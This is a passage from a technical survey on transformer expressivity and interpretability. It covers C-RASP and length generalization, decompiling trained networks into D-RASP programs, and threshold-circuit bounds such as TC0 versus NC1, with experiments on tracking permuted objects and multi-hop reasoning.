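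Languages that look almost alike can differ in whether they have a C-RASP program. The language of strings made from the pieces "ab" and "bbaa" has one, but the language of strings made from "ab" and "aabb" does not.

For the first language, let d be the number of a's minus the number of b's so far. The value of d identifies every state except two, the ones reached by "b" and "bba", which both have d = −1. To tell these apart, we can count the b's that brought d to −1 and subtract the a's that did. The result is 1 after "b" and 0 after "bba".

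The same method fails for the second language. After "aabba" the next letter can be a or b, whereas after "abaab" it must be b. But in both strings, d takes the values 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 in some order, and each letter leads to each value equally often, so the counts can't distinguish the two states. The last letter would distinguish these two strings, so Yang, Veseli and colleagues put a separator after every letter and asked the network for the state at each separator. The network then had to use attention to identify the last letter.

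In one experiment, GPT-2-style transformers without position encodings were trained on 125 regular languages, with strings of up to 50 letters, and tested on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed near-perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages with a C-RASP program, but usually collapsed soon after 50 letters on the others. The pattern didn't change with ten times as much training data. It also held for a second set of 50 languages, which were more complex and had training strings of up to 200 letters.

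The main results show the best run for each language, with settings chosen for their accuracy on the longest test strings. Because this selection favors success, it makes the failures more convincing and the successes less so. The successes show that training can find a general solution, but not how often it does. Averages over the five best successful runs still separate the two groups, but "successful" here means perfect on the training lengths, and the search allowed up to 1,000 attempts per language.

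In 2025, Li and Cotterell reported the conflicting result that transformers failed on languages outside a class smaller than C-RASP. Yang, Veseli and colleagues point out that only three of the languages in that study lay between the two classes. Li and Cotterell also used a different training task, in which networks classified whole strings as valid or invalid instead of tracking the state. Nobody has yet isolated which difference matters. If the training task does, C-RASP membership alone is not enough to predict generalization.

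### Short programs and practical lengths

The theorem about the idealized learner establishes that some training length is sufficient, but does not specify which. For C-RASP in general, no algorithm can compute such a length from the size of the program. Jiang and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can always decide whether a C-RASP program recognizes a trivial language, such as one with no strings. Suppose we could compute a length by which any two programs of a given size that recognize different languages must disagree on some string. We could then compare any program with one that rejects everything, on all strings up to that length, and decide whether the program's language is empty. Since this is impossible in general, the length cannot be computed.

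A variant of parity shows why this matters in practice. Suppose a string is valid only if its number of a's is even and at most 2k. This task has a C-RASP program for every k, because the program can list the permitted counts:

```
#a = 0 or #a = 2 or ... or #a = 2k
```

Transformers do badly even for moderate k, although on a plain reading the theory predicts that they will generalize. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this discrepancy by program size. They proved that for C-RASP₊ and for C-RASP programs of depth 1, a sample exponential in program size is enough for length generalization. The key step is showing that any two different programs of this kind disagree on some string with a short description, such as "a repeated 1,000 times, then b". The learner therefore needs only strings with short descriptions, and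 there are at most exponentially many of them.

The list for restricted parity has k + 1 entries, and they proved that no program in either fragment can be much shorter, so the bound on the sample is exponential in k. A program that checks for more than k a's needs only about log k symbols, because it can write k in binary, so its bound is polynomial in k.

Their experiments tested a four-layer transformer on strings up to three times as long as those in training. When the task was to check whether a string contained more than k a's, accuracy on the longest strings was at least 93.8% for every k from 2 to 64. For restricted parity, it was 93.1% at k = 4, 84.2% at k = 8 and 74.2% at k = 64.

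These parity scores are worse than they look. At k = 8, a rule that ignored parity and accepted every string with at most 16 a's would score about 97% on the longest test strings, because most of the invalid ones have far more a's than that. The 85.6% score at k = 32 is also hard to interpret, because the training strings had at most 50 letters, so the network had no chance to learn the limit of 64 a's.

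The explanation also weakens the original conjecture. The sample bound is only an upper limit, so it allows failure at large k but doesn't predict it. If we cap the number of a's, as any test with strings of limited length does, a program exists even for parity. At such lengths, we have to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones by the size of the program rather than its existence, so the 2023 conjecture's requirement that the program be "short" matters again.

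### What would refute the account

Two kinds of result would count against the theory. The first is reliable generalization on a task with no C-RASP program, for example if a transformer without position encodings trained on parity with strings of up to 50 letters and was still correct at 500 letters across many runs. The second is persistent failure on a task with a short program, despite enough layers, more data and many random starts. Li and Cotterell's result would be an example of the second kind if it held for a larger set of languages.

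For either result to count, researchers must decide beforehand which RASP dialect matches the network's position encodings, how short a program must be, and how long the training strings will be. Otherwise they can explain away any failure by saying that the training strings were too short.

A prediction of length generalization has to specify the form of the answer. Parity has a C-RASP program only if the network may write intermediate steps before answering. Kraus and colleagues describe a program that alternates between writing E (even) and O (odd) until it has written one more mark than there are 1s in the input, and then copies the last mark. For 1101 it writes E, O, E, O, and the answer is odd. The program needs the local operations to copy the mark. A transformer that generalized on parity by writing these steps would confirm the theory.

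All these tests measure behavior. A task is in C-RASP if some C-RASP program solves it, but a network that generalizes on the task may run a different program. Sun and Toneva's permutation checkers, for example, ran six different RASP programs for one task. To find out which program a trained network runs, researchers have to recover it from the network itself. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues do this using a dialect called D-RASP.

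## Extracting RASP programs from trained transformers

D-RASP (Decompiled RASP) keeps the softmax attention and learned matrices of a real transformer, so Huang and colleagues can translate a trained network into a program instead of guessing a program and testing whether the network implements it. They first rewrite the whole network exactly as a very large program, then prune it until people can read it.

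### One attention head as four selectors

A D-RASP program starts with two variables. At position i, `token` is a vector tᵢ with a 1 in the entry for the current token and 0s elsewhere, and `pos` is a vector pᵢ that marks the position in the same way. If the columns of E are the token embeddings and the columns of P are the position embeddings, the residual stream starts as

xᵢ = E tᵢ + P pᵢ

Layer normalization stands in the way of an exact translation, because it divides by a standard deviation that changes with the input. The method assumes that a constant can replace this standard deviation. Normalization is then a linear map, and Q, K and V can absorb it. Leaving out the constant √dₖ, the attention score between positions i and j multiplies out into four terms:

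(Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) = tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)tⱼ + tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKP)pⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀQᵀKE)tⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀQᵀKP)pⱼ

Each term is a selector. The first matrix has a row and a column for every token, so its entry in row 14 and column 23 is the amount that a 14 adds to its attention score for a 23. The last matrix does the same for pairs of positions, and the other two do it for pairs of one token and one position. The coordinates of Q and K have no such meaning on their own.

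Softmax turns the sum of the four selectors into weights αᵢⱼ, and the head produces two new variables, a weighted histogram of tokens Σⱼ αᵢⱼtⱼ and a weighted histogram of positions Σⱼ αᵢⱼpⱼ. Two fixed matrices convert these histograms into the head's exact output.

Later layers work the same way but combine many more variables. In a network with four heads per layer, each head adds its own version of every existing variable, which makes five times as many. The MLP, which the method tries to split into one function per variable, then doubles the total. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head needs a selector for every pair of existing variables, so the four heads of the fourth layer need 4 × 2,000² = 16 million selectors. The full program for one such network, trained to name the most frequent letter in a string, has 16,201,616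 lines.

### Pruning by intervention

Huang and colleagues prune the transformer without ever writing that program out. They first remove connections between whole heads and MLPs, then individual paths through those that remain, and finally pairs of query and key variables. Each connection has a gate, and closing it replaces the signal with a learned constant independent of the input. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output close to the original network's. They then replace the learned matrices with simple primitives where they can, such as "k == q", which attends to positions where the key matches the query.

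The test is match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network agree at every scored position. Extraction succeeds if this reaches 90% on inputs of up to 150 tokens, three times the training length. The network with 16,201,616 lines came down to three:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits = project(a1, inp == out)
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

With no selector, attention is uniform, so a1 is a histogram of the letters in the string. The most frequent letter gets the highest score. A one-layer network for the same task had a full program of 56 lines, which reduced to the same three lines. Both are the letter-counting head from the start of this report, extended to 26 letters.

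Most programs are harder to read. Primitives replaced 34% of the selectors, 30% of the output projections and 19% of the MLP operations, and people have to interpret the rest from heat maps and sample inputs. Using primitives can also make a program less faithful. Match accuracy fell from 92% to 80% for one program and from 94% to 86% for another, so the readable versions miss the 90% standard that the pruned versions met.

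### The geometry of program variables

The translation also fixes how the variables sit in the residual stream. At every layer, the stream is a linear image of the program's variables:

yᵢ = C₁v₁(i) + C₂v₂(i) + … + C_K v_K(i)

where the matrices C come from the network's weights. Suppose a head attends uniformly to a string of a's, b's and c's, and let u_a, u_b and u_c be the vectors it writes for each letter alone. If the letters' shares are h_a, h_b and h_c, the head writes

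h_a u_a + h_b u_b + h_c u_c

The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so this point lies in the triangle with corners u_a, u_b and u_c. With more than three distinct tokens, the triangle becomes a simplex, its higher-dimensional counterpart. The string "a a b a b" lies on the edge between u_a and u_b, three fifths of the way from u_b to u_a.

This formula doesn't require the separate subspaces that Tracr uses. One trained network copies lists drawn from 150 different numbers, and its program has three variables that can each hold any of them. Tracr would need at least 450 dimensions for these variables. The trained network has 64, so it has to use superposition. This can work because each variable normally holds one number at a time. A histogram spread over all 150 numbers could not be recovered, because such histograms form a 149-dimensional simplex, and mapping it into 64 dimensions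 sends many different histograms to the same point.

The formula follows from algebra, so it holds for every network with linear normalization, trained or not. Finding activations inside the simplex is therefore not evidence for an extracted program. The program adds the claims that attention is uniform and that the pruned variables don't matter. Researchers could test these claims by moving the activation to another point in the simplex and checking whether the answer changes to match the histogram at that point. The program is compatible with any angle between u_a and u_b.

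### Copying a list

The copying network reads a start marker, a list such as 14, 23, 6, 9, and a separator, and must then write the list again. Apart from some special handling of the markers, its program is:

```
before = aggregate(select(q=pos, k=pos, k == q-1), token)
next = aggregate(select(q=token, k=before, k == q), token)
prediction = softmax(next)
```

The first line stores the previous token at each position, so `before` is 14 at the position of 23. After the network writes 14, the second line attends to the position where `before` is 14 and retrieves the 23 there. The separator matches the position after the start marker, which retrieves the first number, and a bias towards the end marker stops the copy when no numbers are left.

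An induction head finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and researchers have found such heads in real language models. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) had already used this construction to explain why transformers can learn to copy lists without repeated tokens. The extraction recovered it automatically from a network with two layers and one head in each, the size the construction needs.

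The program would also make errors on lists with repeated items. In the list 14, 23, 14, 6, both 23 and 6 follow a 14, so the second line would return an equal mixture of the two. Huang and colleagues also trained networks to copy lists with repetitions. The best one copied none correctly at lengths of 101 to 150, and they could not decompile it.

### Brackets up to depth four

Another network checks strings of brackets, with a for opening and b for closing, that may nest at most four deep. At each position it must give the set of symbols that could come next. Its program takes a uniform average over the string and applies one function to the result. Each string has exactly one start marker, so the marker's share is 1/n after n tokens, and this gives the function a unit in which to measure depth:

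- a is allowed if share(a) − share(b) < 4 × share(start);
- b is allowed if share(a) > share(b);
- the string may end if share(a) = share(b).

After the start marker and "a a a a", the shares of a, b and the start marker are 4/5, 0 and 1/5. The first condition fails because 4/5 is not less than 4/5, so only b is allowed. After the start marker and "a a b", the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and another a is allowed because 1/4 is less than 1.

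In the triangle with corners for a, b and the start marker, strings at depth k lie on the line share(a) − share(b) = k × share(start). The lines for depths 0 to 4 meet at the midpoint of the side between a and b. Longer strings lie closer to that midpoint, where neighboring depths differ by only 1/n. A network with limited precision therefore cannot distinguish neighboring depths once the strings are long enough.

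Huang and colleagues inferred the three conditions from the function's behavior on sample inputs because no primitive matched the function. For depth limits of 2 and 12, the extracted programs were similar but gave a's and b's unequal weights in the average. These weights may cause errors on much longer strings, although the depth-2 program made none on strings of up to 150 tokens.

### Which networks yield programs

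Huang and colleagues studied 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. For each, they kept the network that generalized best to longer inputs.

| | Generalized | Decompiled | Did not generalize | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This supports the length-generalization conjecture, and other networks for the same tasks fit the pattern. A four-layer copying network was perfect at training lengths but copied none of the longest lists correctly, and the method found no program for it.

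The test itself accounts for part of this pattern. Match accuracy covers lengths up to 150, and a network that fails on long inputs may do so in ways that no short program reproduces. To check this, Huang and colleagues required a match only up to length 50 for six networks that were nearly perfect at training lengths but failed beyond them. Three could then be decompiled, but the other three still could not, which suggests that their mechanisms are complicated even at lengths where they work.

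The pattern also weakened when they trained ten networks per algorithmic task that differed only in their random seed:

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 |
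| copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| reversing | 8 | 9 | 4 |

At least three of these 80 networks yielded a program but did not generalize, and at least three others generalized but did not yield a program. Both properties have a cutoff at 90%, so some of these exceptions may be networks that fell just short of it.

Training with a different random seed often changed a mechanism's location in the network but not the extracted program. The ten networks trained on the most-frequent-letter task had seven different pruned graphs but all yielded the same program. For copying without repeated pairs, the algorithm varied, even within one training run. An early checkpoint matched the last two tokens with two separate selectors. Later in training, the same network combined three tokens in its MLP and matched on the combination, and its accuracy hardly changed.

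A match in outputs is also weaker evidence than a successful interchange intervention. Pruning shows that the remaining connections are enough to reproduce the behavior, but the method also trains constants for closed gates and new MLPs when it splits an old one, so the final program is partly an imitation of the network. This freedom has limits, since the same training failed to produce a match for some networks.

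### When extraction fails

Extraction produced no program for 11 tasks and languages, failing each time at the step that replaces the standard deviation in layer normalization with a constant. These networks may not run any short program, or they may run one that needs real normalization. For example, a network could use normalization to enlarge a tiny difference to full size, as *The Transformer Cookbook* does in hand-built constructions.

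The networks generalized on five of the languages for which the method extracted no program. Four of these have a C-RASP program if local and periodic operations are allowed: strings without 000, brackets up to depth three, and the repetitions of "aaaa" and of "abab". The bracket case looks most like a failure of the method, because the networks for depths 2, 4 and 12 all yielded variants of one program. However, most networks that failed at this step needed many connections even when Huang and colleagues left normalization intact.

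The fifth language is a version of flip-flop in which the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0. It has no C-RASP program, and *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* reported that transformers failed to generalize on it, but Huang and colleagues' network scored 100% on strings up to length 150. They suspect their test strings were too easy. If long runs of 2s are rare, the last symbol other than 2 is usually a few positions back, and a network that checks only recent positions will almost always be right. A test with long runs of 2s would show whether this network is a counterexample to the conjecture.

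### Networks trained to be programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoids extraction failures by changing the network. Each variable has its own block of coordinates, and each head reads and writes particular variables. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) traces the use of separate blocks to Tracr. Training starts with soft mixtures of the possible choices and sharpens them until only one remains for each head. The trained network converts into a Python program that computes the same function, so the method needs no 90% threshold.

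Training such networks is hard. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) reports that one addition network got 90.5% of answers entirely right while its choices were still soft, but the program extracted from the same checkpoint got 14.2%. Per-token accuracy can also mislead. The paper's best ordinary training run for addition got 75% of output tokens right but only 2.7% of complete answers.

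A perfect test score did not guarantee a correct program. One program, which labels each number in a list with how often it occurs, scored 100% on its test set but output 6 when given seven copies of 4. The code counted to seven correctly, but 7 was missing from its list of possible answers because it was never a correct answer in the training examples. Lee and colleagues then ran a similar network on all 335,922 inputs of up to seven values from six symbols, and it got 42 wrong, or about one in 8,000. After they added training examples with larger counts, five retrained networks got every input right. A 90% match between a D-RASP program and its network could hide far more errors than this.

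Readable code can still be hard to understand. Lee and colleagues found that a program for ranking numbers by frequency got one answer wrong because it gave a correct count the wrong weight in the final scores, but they could not recover the whole ranking algorithm. These programs also don't provide evidence about the algorithms or geometry that ordinary training produces, because the architecture forces the model to keep variables separate.

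### Searching for programs directly

Jiang and colleagues search for C-RASP programs without using a network. The search starts from an arbitrary program, changes it at random, and usually keeps changes that reduce its errors on labeled strings or make it shorter. A model checker can then prove that the result accepts the same strings as a reference program, or find a string that only one of them accepts. The search adds that string to its examples and continues.

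This gave an exact program within minutes for strings without 000, one of the five languages above. The program marks each 0 that follows two other 0s and accepts the string if it has marked none. For brackets up to depth three, the search found a program that was right on 98% of held-out strings, but no verified one within its 300-second time limit. The search reached at most 83% accuracy on the training strings for parity and three other languages outside C-RASP.

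Where extraction failed, a verified program still gives researchers a hypothesis to test, though the network may solve the task differently. In the network for strings without 000, they could look for a variable that records whether the previous two symbols were 0s, swap its value between inputs, and check whether the answer changes as the program requires. If it did, the extraction method would have missed a program.

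### What would count in a language model

Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, but they find it plausible that such models contain small programs for particular tasks. Induction heads are the best existing sign of this, but they are only one component of a program. A full test would have to cover a complete task.

Such a test could use a task that the model performs reliably at many lengths, such as copying a list of distinct words. Researchers would extract a program from the model using short prompts, then test it, unchanged, on longer lists and different wording. The account would gain strong support if the program predicted the model's answers, including its errors on lists with repeated words, and if swapping the activations that correspond to the program's variables changed those answers as predicted.

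The account would lose support if the model generalized reliably but needed a different program for each length, or if the program matched the model's answers but interventions on the variables failed. Failing to find any program would be informative only if the method worked on networks known to contain one and could handle real layer normalization and rotary position encodings. The present method covers GPT-2-style networks with absolute position encodings. Huang and colleagues cite work that made normalization linear in GPT-2 models through further training, with little loss in performance, but a program extracted afterwards would describe the retrained model.

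## Threshold circuits and the limits of fixed depth

A RASP program describes one algorithm, whereas circuit complexity concerns which functions a transformer of a given depth can compute, whatever weights training gives it. Its results rule out some explanations of how a model works but hardly restrict feature geometry.

### Majority with one gate or eleven

The simplest threshold gates give every input the same weight. The gate θ≥k outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, and θ≤k outputs 1 if at most k are. The ordinary gates are special cases. With m inputs, θ≥m is AND and θ≥1 is OR, and with one input, θ≤0 is NOT.

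For the five letters "a a b a b", or 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, the single majority gate is θ≥3. The version without threshold gates joins ten three-way ANDs with an OR:

(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄) OR … OR (x₃ AND x₄ AND x₅)

Only x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄ is true here, which is enough. This design needs 352,716 ANDs for 21 bits and about 2 × 10²⁹ for 101 bits. Adding a fixed number of layers makes the circuit smaller, but no fixed number keeps it small at every input length.

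Three classes of problems make this precise. In each, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length n.

- AC0 contains the problems that AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at a fixed depth, with any number of inputs per gate.
- TC0 also allows threshold gates, still at a fixed depth.
- NC1 allows the depth to grow in proportion to log n, but each AND or OR gate has only two inputs.

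AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because majority and parity are in TC0 but not in AC0. The formula θ≥k AND θ≤k is true when exactly k inputs are on, so a threshold circuit can compute parity at a fixed depth by taking an OR of these formulas over all odd k. Parity has no C-RASP program, so TC0 is wider than the class of problems C-RASP can express, and it includes tasks on which transformers fail to generalize to longer inputs.

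TC0 lies inside NC1, and most theorists believe that NC1 is larger. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) calls proving this a fundamental open problem, and *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) still had to assume it. AI systems have since proved other lower bounds that had resisted researchers for decades. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) describes a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. That result does not separate TC0 from NC1, so the arguments below that depend on the separation remain conditional.

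### Simulating a transformer with a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if everything it stores at one position fits into c log₂ n bits, for some constant c. These bits have only n^c possible values, so a circuit can contain a complete table for any function of them, with one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each output bit. The table has depth 3, including the NOT gates.

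The circuit simulates the transformer in six steps:

1. A table turns each token and its position into a starting vector.
2. For each pair of positions, a table gives the attention weight before normalization.
3. For each position, threshold gates add up its n weights.
4. A table combines each weight, the total and the vector being attended to into a weighted vector.
5. Threshold gates add up the n weighted vectors.
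6. A table computes the rest of the layer, including the MLP, the residual connection and layer normalization.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat for every layer. If adding n numbers takes depth D, a transformer with L layers needs a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2D)L, which doesn't depend on n. Only the two additions in each layer need threshold gates, because no other step combines information from all n positions.

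With 1,024 tokens and 20 bits per position, the table for each pair of positions has 2⁴⁰ entries, or about a trillion, and there are a million pairs. The total size is still polynomial in n, so the proof works, but such a circuit explains nothing about the network. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using threshold circuits to describe mechanisms that researchers extract from transformers, but they leave the extraction to future work.

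This theorem is in one respect easier to apply to real models than the theories in earlier sections, because Step 6 covers real layer normalization and any MLP without a bridging assumption. The limit on precision is not a serious obstacle, because real models use a fixed number of bits. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) also cites a later proof that transformers stay within TC0 even with polynomially many bits.

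### Precision, padding, loops and written steps

Other versions of the transformer correspond to other classes:

| Version of the transformer | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| constant number of bits | only problems in AC0 |
| each head attends to a single position | only problems in AC0, even with arbitrary precision |
| log n bits, polynomially many pause tokens | exactly TC0 |
| log n bits, layers repeated about logᵏ n times | exactly TCᵏ |
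| log n bits, about log n written steps | only problems in TC0 |
| log n bits, polynomially many written steps | exactly P |

TCᵏ is like TC⁰, except that depth may grow as logᵏ n. P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Pause tokens are filler symbols, such as "...", appended to the input. London and Kanade's construction assigns each pause token to a gate or wire of a circuit, and two transformer layers then compute one layer of gates. Adding pause tokens therefore allows more gates but not more depth. In their experiments, two-layer models learned parity with pause tokens but apparently could not learn it without them.

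Looping and chain of thought both add depth, but at different rates. A looped transformer passes all its vectors through the same layers repeatedly, updating every position in each loop. In chain of thought, the model generates tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) proved that transformers with logᵏ n loops, where n is the input length, can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ if their vectors may get wider as n grows, whereas logᵏ n chain-of-thought steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. About log n loops are therefore enough for any problem in NC1, which lies inside TC1. But log n chain-of-thought steps stay within TC0, so they are not enough for every problem in NC1 if TC0 and NC1 differ.

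A limit on one pass through the network is therefore not a limit on a model that writes out its reasoning.

### One consequence for geometry

The simulation treats each vector as a string of bits and looks up the result of the next step in a table. Rearranging the feature directions without merging any vectors changes only the table entries, so no measured angle between features can be evidence against the TC0 bound.

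Equal-weight attention, however, does restrict the distances between outputs. If u_a and u_b are the vectors that a head writes for each letter alone, its output for n letters is the average of u_a and u_b, weighted by each letter's share of the input. Changing one b to an a moves the output by (u_a − u_b)/n, whatever the angle between u_a and u_b. For example, the letter-counting head had a margin of 1/n for a lead of one letter.

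To distinguish neighboring counts, the network needs a resolution of about 1/n, or log₂ n bits after the binary point. This is about 10 bits for 1,001 letters and 20 for a million, with one more bit each time the length doubles. Larger readout weights or layer normalization can't separate two counts if rounding has already given them the same value. Floating-point numbers can store a tiny final difference accurately, but the running sum inside the head may reach 1/2 before it arrives at that difference, so the addition still needs the full resolution. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that with a constant number of bits, a transformer cannot attend uniformly to strings of growing length.

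Researchers can test whether a head averages over all n tokens by measuring the distance between its outputs for counts that differ by one. If the head is averaging, this distance should shrink as 1/n. A distance that stays constant as n grows would refute the averaging claim.

### Tracking the order of five objects

The bound is more useful for testing claims about algorithms. Suppose each token reshuffles five objects, and the model must give their order after every token. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) write 42315 for the shuffle that moves the first object to fourth place, keeps the second in second place, and so on. This shuffle turns ABCDE into DBCAE. If 12534 comes next, the order becomes DBAEC.

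This task is complete for NC1, meaning that every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a sequence of such shuffles. If a transformer of fixed depth with log n bits of precision solved the task perfectly at every input length, TC0 and NC1 would be equal.

Composing shuffles is easier with three objects. Each shuffle acts like a rotation of a triangle by zero, one or two places, possibly followed by a flip. A flip reverses the direction of all later rotations. A circuit can therefore check, for every position in parallel, whether the number of earlier flips is odd, use the result to give each rotation a plus or minus sign, and add the signed rotations modulo 3. A fixed-depth threshold circuit can do all the counting this requires, so the task is in TC0. Shuffles of five objects cannot be broken down into counting steps this way.

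Suppose a researcher reports that a 12-layer model tracks the order of five objects by updating it after each token, for sequences of any length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, we can reject this explanation without an experiment. The bound does not rule out the same claim for sequences of up to 100 tokens. But each update needs the result of the previous one, so a model that makes one update per layer can process only 12 tokens this way.

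A 12-layer model can do better by composing shuffles in groups. Because

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

the first layer can combine neighboring pairs, the second can combine pairs into fours, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 tokens. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm. A variant first computes parity, that is, whether an odd or even number of two-object swaps would produce the current order. It then finds the rest of the answer by combining groups.

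### What trained models do

Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models, mainly the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. Before examining the models' internals, they predicted what two kinds of measurement would show for each algorithm.

They first used probing, training linear classifiers to read the current order, or only its parity, from each layer. If a model updates one token at a time, the share of positions with a readable order should grow linearly with depth. If it uses the associative algorithm, the share should roughly double with each layer. If it uses a fixed-depth shortcut, the order should become readable at every position from the same layer.

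The second was an intervention in which they ran the model on one of two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations at all positions up to t with those from the other sequence. In the associative algorithm, after three layers the first shuffle affects the final answer only through the eighth position, which holds the product of the first eight shuffles. Replacing fewer than eight positions should therefore have no effect, and the required number should double with each further layer.

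Every model they analyzed this way matched either the associative algorithm or the parity variant in both measurements. Models whose training differed only in the order of the data sometimes matched different algorithms. In the parity group, the classifiers could recover parity from early layers, and some early attention heads attended mainly to odd shuffles. Interventions in the middle layers of these models produced orders with the wrong parity, as expected if the model computes parity separately. In the associative group, parity was not linearly readable before the last layer. Li and colleagues found no sign of token-by-token updating. They also found no sign of a complete fixed-depth shortcut, even for three objects, where one exists.

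They also found a geometric pattern that no one could have predicted from the bound. In the parity models trained on three objects, the six possible orders formed the corners of a triangular prism, with parity varying along its axis.

Almost all models were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. The failures on five objects are consistent with the bound, but models trained on three objects failed the same way, even though their task is in TC0. Twelve layers of pairwise composition could also, in principle, handle up to 4,096 tokens. The failures just past 100 tokens therefore reflect what the models learned and are not evidence for the depth limit.

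Li and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient. An interchange intervention on one group of shuffles would be a stricter test. If the eighth position holds the product of the first eight shuffles, replacing that product with one from another sequence should change the final answer to exactly the order the algorithm gives with the new product.

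### A lower bound without a conjecture

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a limit that doesn't depend on whether TC0 and NC1 differ. In their task, the prompt contains the tables of L functions, followed by a query. The network must look up a value in the first function's table, use the result and part of the query to look up a value in the second, and so on through the last. The tables appear in the reverse of the order in which they are needed.

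In a model that generates text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The positions that hold the last table therefore have no access to the results needed to select the right entry. Later positions have to retrieve that entry, and each attention layer transfers only a limited number of bits per token. Chen and colleagues show, layer by layer, that many different tables remain indistinguishable at the later tokens. After L layers, some of the tables that are still indistinguishable require different answers.

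The theorem applies to models with L layers, H heads of dimension d, and p bits per number. It shows that they fail whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

A small model can solve the task with one more layer, or with a single layer if it writes L intermediate steps. The proof relies on two restrictions: little information can pass between tokens, and no token can attend to later ones. If every token could attend to every other, a similar proof would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

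The inequality is very weak at realistic sizes. GPT-2 small has 12 heads of dimension 64, so with 16-bit numbers the left side is 12,288. Even for a one-layer model of that width, the theorem would guarantee failure only for prompts of about 10⁶⁵ tokens or more.

### Multi-hop questions

A question such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" also requires one lookup after another, but the facts are in the model's weights, not in the prompt. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models on invented facts about 500 people and 20 relations, then tested them on new combinations. The models had to answer without writing intermediate steps.

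The model needed about 20,000 training questions to learn to answer questions with two lookups, ten times as many for three lookups, and a hundred times as many for four. When Yao and colleagues introduced easier questions first, four lookups required only five times as many training questions as two.

Yao and colleagues then examined the model trained on four lookups. Linear classifiers could identify all the intermediate people from the activations at the last token of the prompt. To test whether the model used this information, they replaced the activation there with one from a question that differed in only one person in the chain. Changing the first person had the largest effect in the first layer, changing the second had an effect mainly in the second and third layers, and changing later people had an effect in later layers.

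So this model works step by step, unlike the models that track shuffles. The size of the intermediate results probably matters. A combined shuffle of five objects has 120 possible results, so storing it takes about 7 bits. In this dataset, each relation links 100 people to 100 others, and storing a combination of two relations can take up to 664 bits. Composing relations before knowing whom the question is about would therefore require the model to store much more information, and with only four lookups, it has enough layers to do them in order.

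Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on depth. If attention doesn't depend on the person named in the question, then for some sets of relations k lookups require at least

k / (8pdH)

layers, where d is now the full width of the residual stream. For GPT-2 small with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound doesn't explain why four lookups are spread over several layers. The evidence for that comes from the interventions. Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this task.

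### Testing depth against length

These numbers support an objection to asymptotic bounds. A particular model has a limited context and a fixed number of bits, so it computes a finite function, and a large enough depth-3 circuit can compute any finite function as a lookup table. No observation of one model can therefore show that its task lies outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their bound allows practical models to solve hard problems when n is small.

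Researchers can still test how the required depth changes with length by training networks with different numbers of layers to track five objects and finding the longest sequence each can learn. Training and testing at the same length would separate this from length generalization. The longest sequence should grow in proportion to the number of layers if the network updates one token at a time, and roughly double with each added layer if it uses the associative algorithm. If neither pattern appears and a fixed number of layers is enough at every length tested, the network must have found some other method.

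Deep networks are also harder to train, so the experiment needs a control, such as adding numbers modulo 120. This task has as many states as there are orders of five objects, but it is in TC0. If the longest learnable sequence depends on depth in the same way for both tasks, the limit probably comes from training. If only the shuffles need more layers as sequences get longer, this supports the claim that depth is the limiting resource.

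Random sequences are suitable for this test. *Ceiling of a Task* shows that, under its assumption about TC0, products of random even shuffles of five objects are also hard to compute, so the difficulty is not confined to a few unusual inputs.

Suppose a fixed-depth network kept tracking five objects perfectly as the sequences grew a thousandfold. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this would hint that the task is in TC0, and so would be evidence against the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, not against their theorem.

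## Tensor networks and analysis from the weights alone

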